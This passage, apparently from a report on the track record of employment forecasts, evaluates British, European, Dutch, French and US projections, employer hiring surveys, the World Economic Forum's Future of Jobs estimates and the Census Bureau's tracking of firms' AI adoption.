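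Wilson, who helped make the British forecasts, summarised earlier evaluations of them in 2011. The average error was about as large as the average change in employment for industries, and slightly smaller than the average change for occupations. Assuming no change would give an error equal to the change that occurred, so the forecasts were roughly as accurate as that assumption for industries and only slightly better for occupations. They also used broader occupational groups than BLS, which should have made the task easier. Wilson attributed much of the error in industries to later revisions of past data and to outside events that the forecasters had to make assumptions about.

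Data problems continued in the successor series. Wilson, Bosworth and colleagues had to revise the projections in *The Skills Imperative 2035* because the Office for National Statistics had miscoded occupations in its labour force survey. The errors affected the main projection and the alternative scenarios, according to revised tables from NFER, a British education research body. An evaluator in 2035 will need to decide whether to score the original or corrected figures.

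The UK government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* starts from the Working Futures model's employment projections for 2020 to 2035 and adds evidence on AI from patents and job advertisements. This evidence includes information that a trend would miss, but using it requires a judgement about how patents and advertisements translate into jobs, and that judgement has no track record.

Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, forecasts employment across Europe. The financial crisis hit almost immediately after its 2008 pilot. Wilson found by far the largest errors in the level of employment and smaller ones in the mix of industries, occupations and qualifications, the same pattern that recessions produce in the US record. Cedefop also asked experts and visitors to its events how its results compared with national forecasts. Of 46 who answered, 26 said the results were very close or pointed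 in the same direction, and 15 saw at least some contradiction. These answers only test whether the forecasts are plausible, and national forecasters may share Cedefop's assumptions. The overlap has since become explicit, as Cambridge Econometrics' *Leading a consortium for Cedefop to produce the Skills Forecast 2023* lists the Maastricht and Warwick teams among its partners.

### Differences from the US projections

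None of these evaluations shows another country forecasting better than BLS, and Wilson's comparison leans in favor of BLS. BLS beat naive forecasts on three of four measures for occupations in Wyatt's evaluation, while many Dutch scores were worse than the benchmark and the British forecasts were barely better than a forecast of no change. The evaluators used different measures and periods, so this is not a ranking.

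Dutch forecasts look six years ahead, which gives a new technology less time to spread before the forecast ends, and ROA can correct its figures each year. Both should reduce errors, but the shorter horizon should also reduce the errors of the naive benchmark, because jobs change less in six years than in ten. The forecasts can therefore be more accurate without the forecasters being more skilful. A six-year horizon also suits a student better than a government planning for changes that may take a decade or more.

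Projections for broad occupational groups have smaller errors partly because the totals hide errors in the individual occupations. The BLS projections for 1988–2000 were much closer for clerical jobs as a whole than for secretaries and typists. A forecaster who published only the clerical total would have looked fairly accurate but missed most of the computer's effect on office work.

Shortage forecasts compare the supply of workers with the demand for them, so they can miss a fall in the number of jobs. If AI halved the demand for translators and half as many people trained for the work, the ratio of supply to demand would stay the same and the rating could still be "good". A student could rely on that rating to find work, but an official would be wrong to read it as a sign that AI had not affected demand for translators.

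## Employers' forecasts of their own hiring and sales

Managers know things about their own firms that industry data leave out, such as which orders have arrived, which staff are about to leave and what machinery the firm has agreed to buy. Since the 1950s economists have tested whether this knowledge makes managers good forecasters by comparing firms' forecasts of their own shipments, sales and hiring with the actual figures. These tests are relevant to technological change because managers who cannot predict next year's hiring are unlikely to predict what a new technology will do to their workforce in five years.

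### Railway shippers

The longest early record comes from American railways. Freight cars were often scarce in the early 1920s, so railways and shippers set up regional boards to share information. From 1927, committees of shippers estimated each quarter how many cars they would need for each commodity. Hultgren's *Forecasts of Railway Traffic* (1955) compared 99 of the national forecasts with the number of cars shippers actually loaded. The average error was 7.5 percent. The worst forecast, for the second quarter of 1932, was 40.5 percent too high.

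Hultgren then tried a rule that required no knowledge of business conditions. For the third quarter of 1937, the rule multiplied second-quarter loadings of 6.06 million cars by 1.11, the average ratio of third-quarter to second-quarter loadings over the previous five years. This gave a forecast of 6.73 million. Shippers loaded 6.41 million, so the error was 4.9 percent. Over all 99 quarters the rule's average error was 6.5 percent, one percentage point lower than that of the shippers' forecasts. The shippers also did worse at predicting whether loadings would be higher or lower than a year earlier. They were wrong 20 times, while a forecaster who assumed that the latest direction would continue would have been wrong 14 times.

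The rule had an unfair advantage because it used complete figures for the quarter that had just ended, while the Midwest board asked shippers for their forecasts about six weeks before the new quarter began. According to Hart's *Quantitative Evidence for the Interwar Period on the Course of Business Expectations* (1960), precise loadings for the previous quarter became available only several weeks after the forecast. Hultgren thought the figures could have been ready in time, since the railways counted loadings daily. But the gap of one percentage point is small enough that the shippers' earlier deadline might explain it.

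Robert Ferber of the University of Illinois had reached a similar result in a 1953 book on the same forecasts. According to Hart, Ferber found that simple extrapolation was more accurate than the shippers' forecasts between the wars, though the forecasts had more predictive value after 1945. Ferber also noticed that the shippers seemed to expect every trend to reverse. After a year of rising traffic, they forecast a fall of more than half the gain.

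Ferber (1960), in *The Railroad Shippers' Forecasts and the Illinois Employers' Labor Force Anticipations*, blamed the wording of the question for errors in the shippers' forecasts. The boards asked shippers to compare the coming quarter with the same quarter of the previous year. Suppose a firm loads 100 cars one winter, then 105, 110 and 115 in the next three quarters, and 120 the following winter. Its traffic has grown 20 percent in a year. A traffic manager who expects growth to slow might forecast 8 percent more than last spring's 105 cars, or about 113. The manager means to forecast growth, but 113 cars would be a drop from the current 120.

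Hart therefore judged the forecasts as what they were meant to be, estimates of change from a year earlier. For manufactured goods between 1927 and 1939, the shippers got the direction right in 41 of 47 quarters, but they usually forecast less than half of the change that occurred. Hart fitted an equation to correct this:

estimated ratio = 0.997 + 2.269 × (e − 1.026)

Here e is forecast loadings divided by actual loadings a year earlier. If shippers forecast a 10 percent fall, e is 0.90 and the corrected ratio is 0.71, a fall of 29 percent. The corrected forecasts accounted for 89 percent of the variation in actual changes, compared with 76 percent for a rule based on the previous quarter's change.

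Hart left out four quarters in which business turned sharply, but including them lowered the 89 percent only to 87. A bigger problem is that Hart tested the equation on the quarters used to fit it. Someone reading the forecasts in 1930 could not have known to more than double the predicted change. The shippers did know something about their own traffic, but users would have needed years of past errors to learn it from the forecasts.

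The correction also cannot fix the forecasts' errors at turning points. The shippers expected traffic to increase in the last quarters of 1929, 1937 and 1948, when it began to fall below its level of a year earlier, and they missed the recovery of 1933. Klug, Landon-Lane and White (2002), in *How Could Everyone Have Been So Wrong*, used the same forecasts to show that the scale of the Great Depression surprised businesses.

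### Illinois employers and the area skill surveys

After 1946 the Illinois Department of Labor asked firms how many people they employed and how many they would employ two and four months later, "provided an adequate supply of labor will be available". A personnel manager or an assistant usually replied, and sometimes a clerk signed the form. Ferber scored the replies of large firms, mostly around Chicago, from July 1952 to December 1955. He compared them with a benchmark that assumed employment would stay at its current level, with a seasonal adjustment for transport equipment.

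| Industry | Two months ahead: employers' error | Benchmark | Four months ahead: employers' error | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, except meat packing | 2.4% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| Meat packing | 5.5% | 5.9% | 8.2% | 13.6% |
| Iron and steel | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Fabricated metals | 2.0% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Non-electrical machinery | 2.8% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| Transport equipment | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7% | 19.9% |
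| Cars and parts | 4.2% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 9.2% |

Employers beat the benchmark in five of the seven industries two months ahead and in all seven four months ahead. This is stronger evidence of skill than exists for most official projections, but it comes from only three to twelve firms per industry. Ferber also left out errors that strikes had clearly caused, which probably makes the forecasts look better than they were.

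Employers' forecasts tended to be too high. Car makers overestimated their employment in 90 percent of their two-month forecasts, and two-month forecasts were too high on average in every industry. Douglas Hartle of the University of Toronto, in a comment published with Ferber's paper, reported a similar bias in a Canadian government survey of 700 establishments. The bias was clear in six-month forecasts but not in three-month ones.

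Hartle also found that about half of employers' forecasts, in Canada and elsewhere, were for no change. Some managers expected no change, but others may have been unsure or may have wanted to get rid of the questionnaire while appearing to cooperate. A forecast of no change is the same as the benchmark, so any skill employers showed came from the other half. Managers also tended to give the same figure for two months ahead as for four, and Ferber concluded that the four-month forecasts added little.

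In the 1950s and 1960s, American officials ran area skill surveys, which asked employers in a city or region the much harder question of how many workers they would need in each occupation in later years. The officials used the totals to plan training. In *Occupational job requirements, a short-cut approach to long-range forecasting*, Medvin (1967) called this the best-known and longest-used way to forecast long-range demand for occupations. But the surveys had drawn severe criticism because they were slow and expensive, and because most employers "are not good economists".

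One such survey could cost as much as $100,000. Medvin proposed a substitute that would cover 150 areas for up to $200,000. A local analyst would list the jobs that had stayed open for 30 days or more at the employment office, add the national outlook from the BLS *Handbook*, and adjust the result using local knowledge and a few visits to trade associations. This would have replaced employers' expectations with those of BLS, whose projections for 1960–75 had an average error of about 21 percent. The criticisms of employer surveys alone do not establish that the substitute would have been more accurate.

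### Planned hires in France

Late each year since 2002, the French public employment service, France Travail (Pôle emploi until 2024), has asked each establishment how many people it intends to hire in the coming year and in which of about 200 occupations. Employers count replacements as well as new posts, and part-time and seasonal jobs as well as permanent ones.

For 2025 the agency contacted 1.79 million of the 2.42 million establishments covered, and 446,000 (25 percent) replied, according to *Besoins en Main-d'œuvre 2025* (2025). The response rate in Normandy was similar for the 2026 round, when France Travail (2026) received replies from 22,650 of 82,200 establishments. Statisticians weight the replies to represent all employers outside central government and state-owned companies. This corrects for differences in size and industry, but not for the possibility that employers with hiring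 plans are more willing to answer.

In June 2011, interviewers telephoned establishments that had described their plans six months earlier, and about 15,000 answered. Pôle emploi's *Enquête complémentaire « Besoins en Main-d'Œuvre 2011 »* (2011) reports what had changed.

| | Planned hires in December 2010 | Planned none | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of establishments | 18.0% | 82.0% | 100% |
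| Share that had hired in 2011 or still expected to | 80.9% | 23.5% | 33.9% |
| Hires planned in December | 1,542,000 | 0 | 1,542,000 |
| Hires already made by June | 1,071,000 | 635,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Hires made or expected for the whole year | 1,954,000 | 1,178,000 | 3,132,000 |

Within half a year, employers had hired more people than they had planned to hire in all of 2011. Establishments that had not planned to hire anyone made more than a third of those hires. The expected total for the year doubled, though almost half of the new figure was still a forecast.

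Most establishments with hiring plans kept to them, and only about 5 percent of establishments lowered their plans. The main error was unforeseen hiring. Of the establishments that hired more than planned, 55 percent cited unexpected departures or absences, and 51 percent cited a rise in business. Managers can plan to open new posts, but they usually do not know months ahead who will resign.

More recent figures show the same pattern. France Travail's *Enquête besoins en main-d'œuvre* (2025) reports that 28.2 percent of establishments planned to hire in 2024, but 39.5 percent said in a telephone survey at the end of that year that they had tried to. So at least 11 percent of all establishments, or more than a quarter of those that tried to hire, had not planned to. Of all the establishments that tried to hire, 74.9 percent filled every post and 6.9 percent filled none.

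The survey was also misleading about the trend. The share of establishments planning to hire fell from 31.0 percent for 2023 to 28.2 percent for 2024, but the share that tried to hire was the same in both years. Hiring may still have fallen if establishments hired fewer people each.

Officials in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, compared a similar survey with the declarations that employers must file before each hire, and found errors in the other direction. Observatoire Emploi-Formation's *Analyse de la concrétisation des projets d'embauche* (2026) followed 266 firms that had planned 940 hires for 2025. By the end of September, only about a third of the firms (90) had hired anyone, and they had made 470 hires, half the number planned.

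This result is compatible with the French one. The New Caledonian officials followed only firms that had announced plans, so they missed hires by firms that had announced none, and those hires made the largest difference in France. They also stopped following firms three months before the end of the year. The territory was still recovering from a political and economic crisis that began in May 2024, and the officials thought the crisis had made employers cautious.

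Of the 90 firms that did hire, 78 took on exactly as many people as they had announced. The uncertainty was whether a firm would hire at all, which varied widely by size and sector. Firms with 30 to 49 employees made 90 percent of their planned hires, and firms with no employees made 6 percent. Health and social care employers made 119 percent, manufacturers 22 percent, and banks and insurers 7 percent. With so few firms, a handful of large plans could account for some of these differences.

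Employers can also hire fewer people than planned because of a shortage of workers. Among French establishments that did not fill all their posts in 2024, 80 percent said they had found no suitable candidates, and 21 percent said their need had changed or disappeared. A firm that wanted ten welders and found six may have forecast its own needs correctly. The Illinois officials had anticipated this problem and asked employers to assume that enough workers would be available.

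Hiring plans are also not forecasts of employment, because an employer can hire hundreds of people in a year and still finish it with a smaller workforce. For 2025, French employers expected 42 percent of their hires to cover temporary surges in work, 29 percent to replace people who had left for good, 9 percent to cover absences, and only 21 percent to be for new activities.

### Asking managers for probabilities

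The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty with academic economists. Each month, executives at US firms give five possible outcomes for their firm's sales or employment a year ahead, from lowest to highest, and assign each a probability. The probabilities show how sure an executive is, which a single figure would not.

Suppose an executive at a firm with 100 workers answers as follows.

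| | Lowest | Low | Middle | High | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in a year's time | 90 | 97 | 100 | 104 | 112 |
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results gives an expected workforce of 100.4. The standard deviation, which measures how far the outcomes typically lie from that average, is 5.4 workers. A year later, the economists can check whether firms that expected to grow did grow, and whether firms that gave wide ranges made larger errors.

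Altig and colleagues (2022), who designed the survey, found that firms' expectations strongly predicted their later growth, and that executives who expressed more uncertainty tended to make larger forecast errors. The executives choose their own five outcomes, so the questionnaire does not push them towards a typical answer, as fixed bands might.

Jose Maria Barrero, one of the survey's designers, used its data to look for systematic errors. Managers' sales forecasts were not too high on average, unlike the employment forecasts in Illinois. But managers underestimated how far sales could stray from their forecasts, and they relied too much on recent results, expecting too much after good ones and too little after bad ones. The railway shippers made the opposite mistake, expecting every trend to reverse. This supports Ferber's view that the wording of their question caused the error.

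Executives are more overconfident when they forecast something outside their control. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) studied finance chiefs' forecasts of US stock market returns, collected through the Duke survey that became the CFO Survey. The finance chiefs each gave a range of returns, with a 10 percent chance that the actual return would fall below it and a 10 percent chance that it would fall above it. About 80 percent of actual returns should therefore have fallen inside the ranges, but far fewer did.

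Finance chiefs who answer in the same quarter are all forecasting the same market, so a single crash can fall outside nearly all of their ranges at once. Thousands of answers are therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Still, the study covered about ten years of forecasts, and executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own firms' projects. Some of the overconfidence therefore seems to be a trait of the executives and not just a result of forecasting the market.

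### Plans and guesses

Employers have forecast most accurately when predicting their own total employment or sales over the next few months or the next year, because much of the outcome depends on decisions they have already made. An insurer that has bought claims software and announced it to staff can estimate fairly well how many clerks it will employ next spring.

There is much less evidence on longer-range forecasts, and there are reasons to expect them to be less accurate. Each extra month brings events that no manager planned, such as the resignations that upset the French forecasts. In Illinois, employers' average error across the seven industries rose from 3.1 percent at two months to 5.2 percent at four. The same insurer cannot know what its rivals will charge in five years, whether cheaper claims handling will bring in more customers, or what the next version of the software will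 do, so its answer about 2031 is a guess about all three. If the question is about the whole economy, the insurer also lacks inside knowledge, and averaging hundreds of such answers cannot remove an error they share.

Technology surveys often combine these difficulties, because researchers ask managers about jobs several years ahead, sometimes across a whole industry. Researchers also ask about particular kinds of work, whereas the employers in Illinois and in the Survey of Business Uncertainty forecast only their total workforce. An employer might predict its headcount accurately but misjudge which jobs a machine will replace. If a technology abruptly changes the demand for workers, employers will face the kind of turning point that the railway shippers repeatedly missed.

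## The World Economic Forum's Future of Jobs surveys

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs* series, the best-known survey about technology and jobs, asks large employers which kinds of jobs will grow or shrink over about five years and how much work machines will take over. Employers can forecast their own total headcount fairly well a few months ahead, but these questions are much harder. The Forum converts the answers into numbers of jobs lost and gained by a set year. It has published five editions since 2016, and the target years of the first three have passed.

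The table omits the 2023 edition, which also gave a five-year outlook. The size of the 2020 sample comes from VICE's *A Data-Driven Guide to Whether a Machine Will Be Doing Your Job* (2020), and the job totals to 2030 come from State of AI, a website that summarises research.

| Edition | Responses | Workers they employ | Average per response | Economies | Target year | Jobs lost | Jobs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
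| 2016 | 371 | 13.5 million | 36,500 | 15 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2.0 million |
| 2018 | 313 | 15.1 million | 48,300 | 20 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million |
| 2020 | 291 | 7.7 million | 26,500 | 26 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | over 14 million | about 14,000 | 55 | 2030 | 92 million | 170 million |

Between 2016 and 2018, the Forum's forecast changed from a net loss of 5 million jobs to a net gain of 58 million. Employers may have become more optimistic, but the Forum also changed its method, which strongly affects the totals.

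### From percentages to job counts

For the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016), employers estimated how employment in particular occupations would change between 2015 and 2020. The Forum grouped these occupations into job families, calculated an average growth rate for each family, and multiplied that rate by the family's total employment in the economies the report covered.

| Job family | Workers | Growth rate | Change in jobs |
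|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative | 96.9 million | −4.91% | −4,759,000 |
| Manufacturing and production | 98.7 million | −1.63% | −1,609,000 |
| Business and financial operations | 70.3 million | +0.70% | +492,000 |
| Computer and mathematical | 12.6 million | +3.21% | +405,000 |

The Forum added up 12 job families in this way to get the 7.1 million losses and 2.0 million gains. The survey supplied the growth rates but not the numbers of workers. The Forum had no comparable figures for China, which had 770 million of the 1.86 billion workers in the 15 economies. It also gave no result for seven families, including farming, hospitality, transport and health care practitioners. The remaining 12 had about 516 million workers, so the headline totals for the 15 economies covered little more than a quarter of their workforce.

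The averages have a further weakness. The Forum weighted each occupation by how often employers mentioned it, assuming that occupations with more mentions also had more workers. If 30 firms expect the number of data analysts to grow by 6 percent and 10 firms expect the number of database administrators to fall by 2 percent, the weighted average is growth of 4 percent. But if the two occupations have equal numbers of workers, the true figure is 2 percent. The Forum had asked firms to list specialist jobs that were critical to their strategy as well as their largest occupations, so some small occupations probably received too much weight.

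A more serious problem is that the growth rates have two possible meanings. The Forum's appendix describes them as compound annual rates, but the published job losses equal the number of workers multiplied by the rate only once. If office jobs shrank by 4.91 percent a year, 22 percent of them would disappear in five years, a loss of 21.6 million jobs instead of the published 4.8 million. Treating all 12 rates as annual raises the net loss from 5.1 million to about 23 million. If the rates instead cover the whole five years, the published net loss is right, but office jobs would shrink by only about 1 percent a year, which fits poorly with the Forum's warning that routine office functions were "at risk of being decimated".

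For the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2018*, employers instead estimated the shares of their workforce in emerging, stable and declining roles, both at the time and in 2022. They expected emerging roles to rise from 16 to 27 percent and declining roles to fall from 31 to 21 percent. The Forum calculated that this meant 0.98 million jobs lost and 1.74 million gained at the companies surveyed. It then extrapolated to all workers at large firms outside agriculture, using employment estimates and projections from the International Labour Organization and other bodies' data on firm size.

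Both global totals are about 76 times the totals for the sample, which implies a base of roughly 1.16 billion workers. The job losses in the sample are hard to reproduce. A fall of 10 percentage points in a workforce of 15.1 million would be 1.5 million jobs, not 0.98 million. Growth in the companies' total workforce would reduce the loss, but no single growth rate gives both the published loss and the published gain, even allowing for rounding. One possible explanation is that the percentages are averages in which every company counts equally, while the job counts allow for company size. In that case, the 75 and 133 million were not calculated from the published percentages.

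In *The Future of Jobs Report 2020*, the World Economic Forum estimated that 12 million more jobs would be created than displaced, even though employers expected declining roles to shrink more than emerging roles would grow as a share of their workforce. They expected declining roles to fall from 15.4 to 9 percent, a loss of 6.4 points, and emerging roles to rise from 7.8 to 13.5 percent, a gain of 5.7 points.

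Growth in the total workforce can explain the difference. Let E₀ be the workforce in 2020 and E₁ the workforce in 2025, in millions. If the Forum used the same method as in 2018, then

0.154E₀ − 0.09E₁ = 85

0.135E₁ − 0.078E₀ = 97

The headline figures imply a workforce that grows from about 1,467 million to 1,566 million, or by 7 percent, which is plausible over five years. If the workforce had stayed at 1,467 million, the same survey answers would have given 94 million jobs displaced and 84 million created, a net loss of 10 million. The net gain in the headline therefore seems to come from a projection of total employment that employers did not make.

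The totals from different editions are not comparable either, because the base changes. The Forum wrote in 2020 that job destruction was accelerating. The number of displaced jobs had risen from 75 to 85 million, but their share of the implied base had fallen from 6.5 to 5.8 percent.

### Do machines do more of the work?

Employers told the Forum in 2018 that machines accounted for 29 percent of the hours spent on tasks at their companies, and they expected that share to reach 42 percent by 2022. The Forum also predicted in a press release, reprinted in Insurance-Canada.ca's *By 2025, Machines Will Perform More Tasks Than Humans* (2018), that machines would do more than half of current tasks by 2025.

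Companies do not usually record how many hours of work their machines do, so nobody can check these shares directly. But the forecast implies a rise in productivity, which governments measure. Suppose people work 71 of the 100 hours that a company's tasks take. If people need only 58 hours for the same tasks four years later, output per hour worked has risen by 22 percent, or more than 5 percent a year. Productivity in the large rich economies grew far more slowly between 2018 and 2022.

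The comparison is not exact, because large companies may have automated faster than the rest of the economy, and employees who hand a task to a machine may spend the time on something less productive. Still, the gap is so wide that machines almost certainly did not reach 42 percent by 2022. In 2020 employers expected people and machines to spend equal time on current tasks by 2025. Reaching that split from a machine share of 29 percent in 2018 would also have required productivity growth of about 5 percent a year, which did not happen.

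### The speed of change in jobs

The 2020 survey can be used to check the 2018 forecast of emerging and declining roles. In 2018, employers reported that emerging roles made up 16 percent of the workforce and expected the share to reach 27 percent by 2022. In 2020, halfway through the forecast period, employers put it at 7.8 percent, less than half the 2018 figure. They put declining roles at 15.4 percent, already well below the 21 percent expected for 2022.

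The two sets of answers are probably not comparable, because different companies answered and employers decide for themselves which roles are emerging. Once data analysts are common, a company may stop counting them as an emerging role, even if it is still hiring them. Taken literally, the answers would mean that the rise in emerging roles had reversed and that declining roles had fallen much faster than expected.

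Official data offer a better test. The mix of US jobs changed by 8.9 percent between 2012 and 2022, as measured by the dissimilarity index. Employers surveyed in 2018 expected more change than that in only four years. The shifts they expected give an index of 11 percent, and the true figure would be higher, because grouping hundreds of roles into a few categories hides any shifts within each category.

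The 2020 forecast was closer to the usual pace. Its index was 6.4 percent over five years, while the US job mix changed by 10.55 percent in the decade to 2024. US data are only a rough guide to big multinational employers, but those employers would have to be very unusual to explain the gap between the 2018 forecast and the US pace.

BLS analysts have usually made the opposite error. This may be partly because they start from past staffing patterns and need a reason to depart from them, whereas the Forum asks employers directly about disruption.

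### Occupations and technologies

The Forum's lists of growing and declining roles look more accurate than its numerical forecasts. In 2016 employers expected the largest losses in office and administrative work, and that group's share of US jobs fell by about 2 percentage points between 2014 and 2024. They also named data analysts as a role that nearly every industry would need. BLS was slower to anticipate this demand and greatly underestimated the growth in data scientists.

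Most of the declines were easy to predict, however. In 2018 employers named data entry clerks, telemarketers and bank tellers as increasingly redundant. All three occupations had already been shrinking for years in the United States. A forecaster who simply extended those trends would have chosen the same occupations. The Forum also noted that the shifts reflected existing trends.

Some entries in the Forum's 2018 table of stable, new and redundant roles could hardly have turned out wrong. General and operations managers appeared in all three columns, each of which listed 21 roles. Customer service workers appeared as both new and redundant, although two years earlier the Forum had written that mobile internet technology would make customer service roles obsolete. The Forum explained, correctly, that a role may be growing in one industry and shrinking in another, but such a list doesn't help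 a student decide whether to become a manager.

Employers also said in 2018 which of 19 technologies their companies were likely or very likely to have adopted by 2022.

| Technology | Share of companies likely to adopt it by 2022 |
|---|---|
| Big data analytics | 85% |
| Machine learning | 73% |
| Cloud computing | 72% |
| Blockchain (distributed ledgers) | 45% |
| Autonomous transport | 40% |
| Quantum computing | 36% |
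| Humanoid robots | 23% |

Some of these expectations were clearly too high. Quantum computers were still experimental in 2022, and very few companies had humanoid robots at work. Driverless lorries began hauling freight commercially in Texas only in 2025, although some mines and warehouses had used driverless vehicles for years. The figure for machine learning is harder to judge because government surveys that found much lower use of AI also covered small firms.

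A loose definition of adoption may account for part of the error. A bank that lets two researchers experiment on a quantum computer over the internet could report adoption, and so could a retailer with one robot in its lobby. But companies also met barriers to new technology. In the 2020 survey, 55 percent cited a lack of skills in the local labour market, and 39 percent cited an insufficient understanding of the opportunities.

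The Forum also wrote in 2020 that adoption had clearly accelerated over the previous two years among the companies surveyed. But the accompanying chart shows how likely companies thought they were to adopt each technology by 2025, and the 2018 answers are a reason to discount such intentions.

Employers were more cautious about AI in 2016, and they were right. Only 7 percent named it as one of the main trends that would affect their industry by 2020. They expected it to reduce employment slightly, but the Forum concluded that they did not think AI would advance enough by then to affect jobs widely.

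### Why nobody can check the totals

The Forum's most widely quoted results, its totals of jobs displaced and created, cannot be checked against outcomes. Statistical agencies count how many people work in each occupation, not how many jobs disappeared because of "a shift in the division of labour between humans and machines", the cause the Forum gave for its 75 million and 85 million displaced jobs. Suppose a bank has 1,000 tellers and 200 software developers, and five years later has 700 tellers and 350 developers. A new app, a merger or a fall in the number of customers could have caused the change, and the bank itself may not know how much each contributed.

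The pandemic makes the forecasts even harder to check. It began in the target year of the 2016 forecast and halfway through the period of the 2018 forecast, and it temporarily eliminated far more jobs than the Forum had attributed to technology in its 2016 forecast.

A forecast of a net gain in jobs is likely to look right whatever technology does, because world employment usually grows with the population. A fair test would require a list of the occupations in each category and a count of their workers at large companies at the start and end of the forecast period. The Forum has published examples of the roles but no such count. It also described its total for 2022 as one of "a range of estimates".

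State of AI reports that the forecast for 2030 amounts to disruption of 22 percent of all jobs. If that percentage combines the 92 million jobs displaced with the 170 million created, the base is about 1.2 billion jobs. An evaluator in 2030 will still face the same difficulty of identifying which jobs are new.

### Who takes part

For the 2016 edition, the Forum approached 2,450 companies, and 371 (15 percent) answered. It targeted the 100 largest employers in each industry and the 50 largest in each country, and added some fast-growing smaller companies from its own network. It dropped Argentina, Colombia, Egypt, Nigeria, Russia and South Korea because too few companies there replied. The low response rate could bias the results if companies with ambitious plans for technology are more likely to answer a survey about the future of work. The Forum has not published a comparison of companies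 that answered with those that did not.

Some industries had very few respondents. In the 2016 table of the trends that companies in each industry considered most important, every percentage for health care is a multiple of 10, which suggests that only about ten companies answered. These companies expected employment in health care to fall slightly, although the Forum acknowledged that many observers predicted substantial growth because of ageing populations. The company databases that the Forum used did not include public hospitals, which employ many health workers.

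The mix of companies also changes from one edition to the next. Consumer businesses employed 12 percent of the workers covered in 2016 and 28 percent in 2018, while the share at information and communication technology companies fell from 18 to 5 percent. A supermarket chain and a telephone company have different plans for cashiers and engineers, so the average answer would have changed even if every company's plans had stayed the same. The average employer surveyed also became much smaller as the number of responses rose above 1,000 in 2025. The Forum could measure real changes in expectations by surveying the same companies again, as the CFO Survey does.

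The World Economic Forum's 2018 survey excluded small and medium-sized businesses and the informal sector, which includes street vendors and others who work without formal contracts. Even a perfect sample of large companies would therefore have missed much of the labour market. These omissions could bias the results in either direction, because small companies may adopt technology more slowly but may also create many of the new jobs.

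Nearly half of the respondents in 2016 were heads of human resources, and another third were senior executives or board members. Heads of human resources know which jobs their company struggles to fill and how much training it provides, but they depend on colleagues to judge what the technology can do. They also have a professional interest in recruitment and retraining, the remedies the Forum concentrates on. The staffing companies Adecco and ManpowerGroup and the consultancy Mercer, which supported the first survey as partners, shared that interest. These interests are a reason to prefer data on what companies did, though they are not evidence that anyone distorted the answers.

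### The Forum's defence

The World Economic Forum wrote in 2016 that its survey was designed to show what leading employers expect to happen, when, and what they propose to do about it. It hoped to be "roughly right rather than precisely wrong", and warned readers against generalising from the results to a whole industry or country. In 2018 it also advised caution about its estimates of 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created, but said they were useful for showing how workers would need to adapt.

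This defence is reasonable for much of the content. Companies' plans can influence their suppliers and competitors, and a government designing training courses may want to know that employers report a shortage of data specialists. As with the Dutch forecasts of shortages, a useful warning may also help prevent what it predicts.

The defence is weaker for the global totals. The Forum explained in its 2016 appendix that it calculated absolute job numbers only as an illustration, to keep the focus on how job types compared with each other. But it titled the press release *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) and put the net loss in the first line of its summary. In the 2018 edition it called the expected shifts "reasonable forecasts". Publicising a number with a date attached invites readers to treat it as a prediction, and many of them will never see the appendix.

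The 2025 edition remains the latest in the series, but the Forum has since followed employers' views through smaller, less quantitative exercises. The World Economic Forum's *Our insights and tools* lists a May 2026 outlook written in consultation with a community of more than 130 heads of personnel. Half of the leaders expected the availability of talent to improve, and 30 percent expected it to worsen. The Forum also offers a report with alternative scenarios for how generative AI could change the workplace. Scenarios suit such an uncertain subject better than a single total because a company can prepare for several outcomes, but nobody can score their accuracy unless the Forum attaches probabilities to them.

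## The US Census Bureau's survey of firms' AI use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to be using it in the next six months. Six months later, anyone can compare the share that expected to use AI with the share that does. By contrast, the World Economic Forum's totals of jobs lost and gained are nearly impossible to check.

Both questions are part of the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million employers each year and divides it into six panels of about 200,000. It surveys one panel in each two-week period, so each business is surveyed every 12 weeks for a year. The sample covers most private industries but leaves out farms, railways and government.

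Businesses do not have to reply to the survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports a response rate of about 16 percent in the winter of 2023–24. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 10 percent, or 117,000 businesses, two years later. The Bureau adjusts for differences in response by state, industry and size, but its top size class starts at 20 workers, so a restaurant with 25 staff and a bank with 100,000 are in the same class. It also cannot adjust for managers who reply because AI interests them.

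The person who answers the survey may know little about the firm's technology. When the Bureau tested the questions in 2023, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know the company's technical plans. They tended to choose "do not know", which complicates the scoring.

### Expected use and actual use

Bonney and colleagues found that 3.7 percent of firms used AI in September 2023 and 5.4 percent in late February 2024. The share expecting to use it within six months rose from 6.3 percent to 6.6 percent over the same period, and the later figure was a forecast for early autumn 2024. The table compares expectations with later use.

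| When the Bureau asked | Expected to use AI within six months | Using AI about six months later | Expected minus actual, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 6.3% | 5.4% (February 2024) | +0.9 |
| Early 2025 | about 9% | about 9% (end of June 2025) | about 0 |
| Early autumn 2025 | about 14% | question reworded | cannot be scored |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | over 20% | just over 21% (second quarter of 2026) | slightly negative |
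| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 21.7% (July 2026) | about 0 |
| April 2026 | about 22% | 24.6% (early October 2026) | −2.6 |

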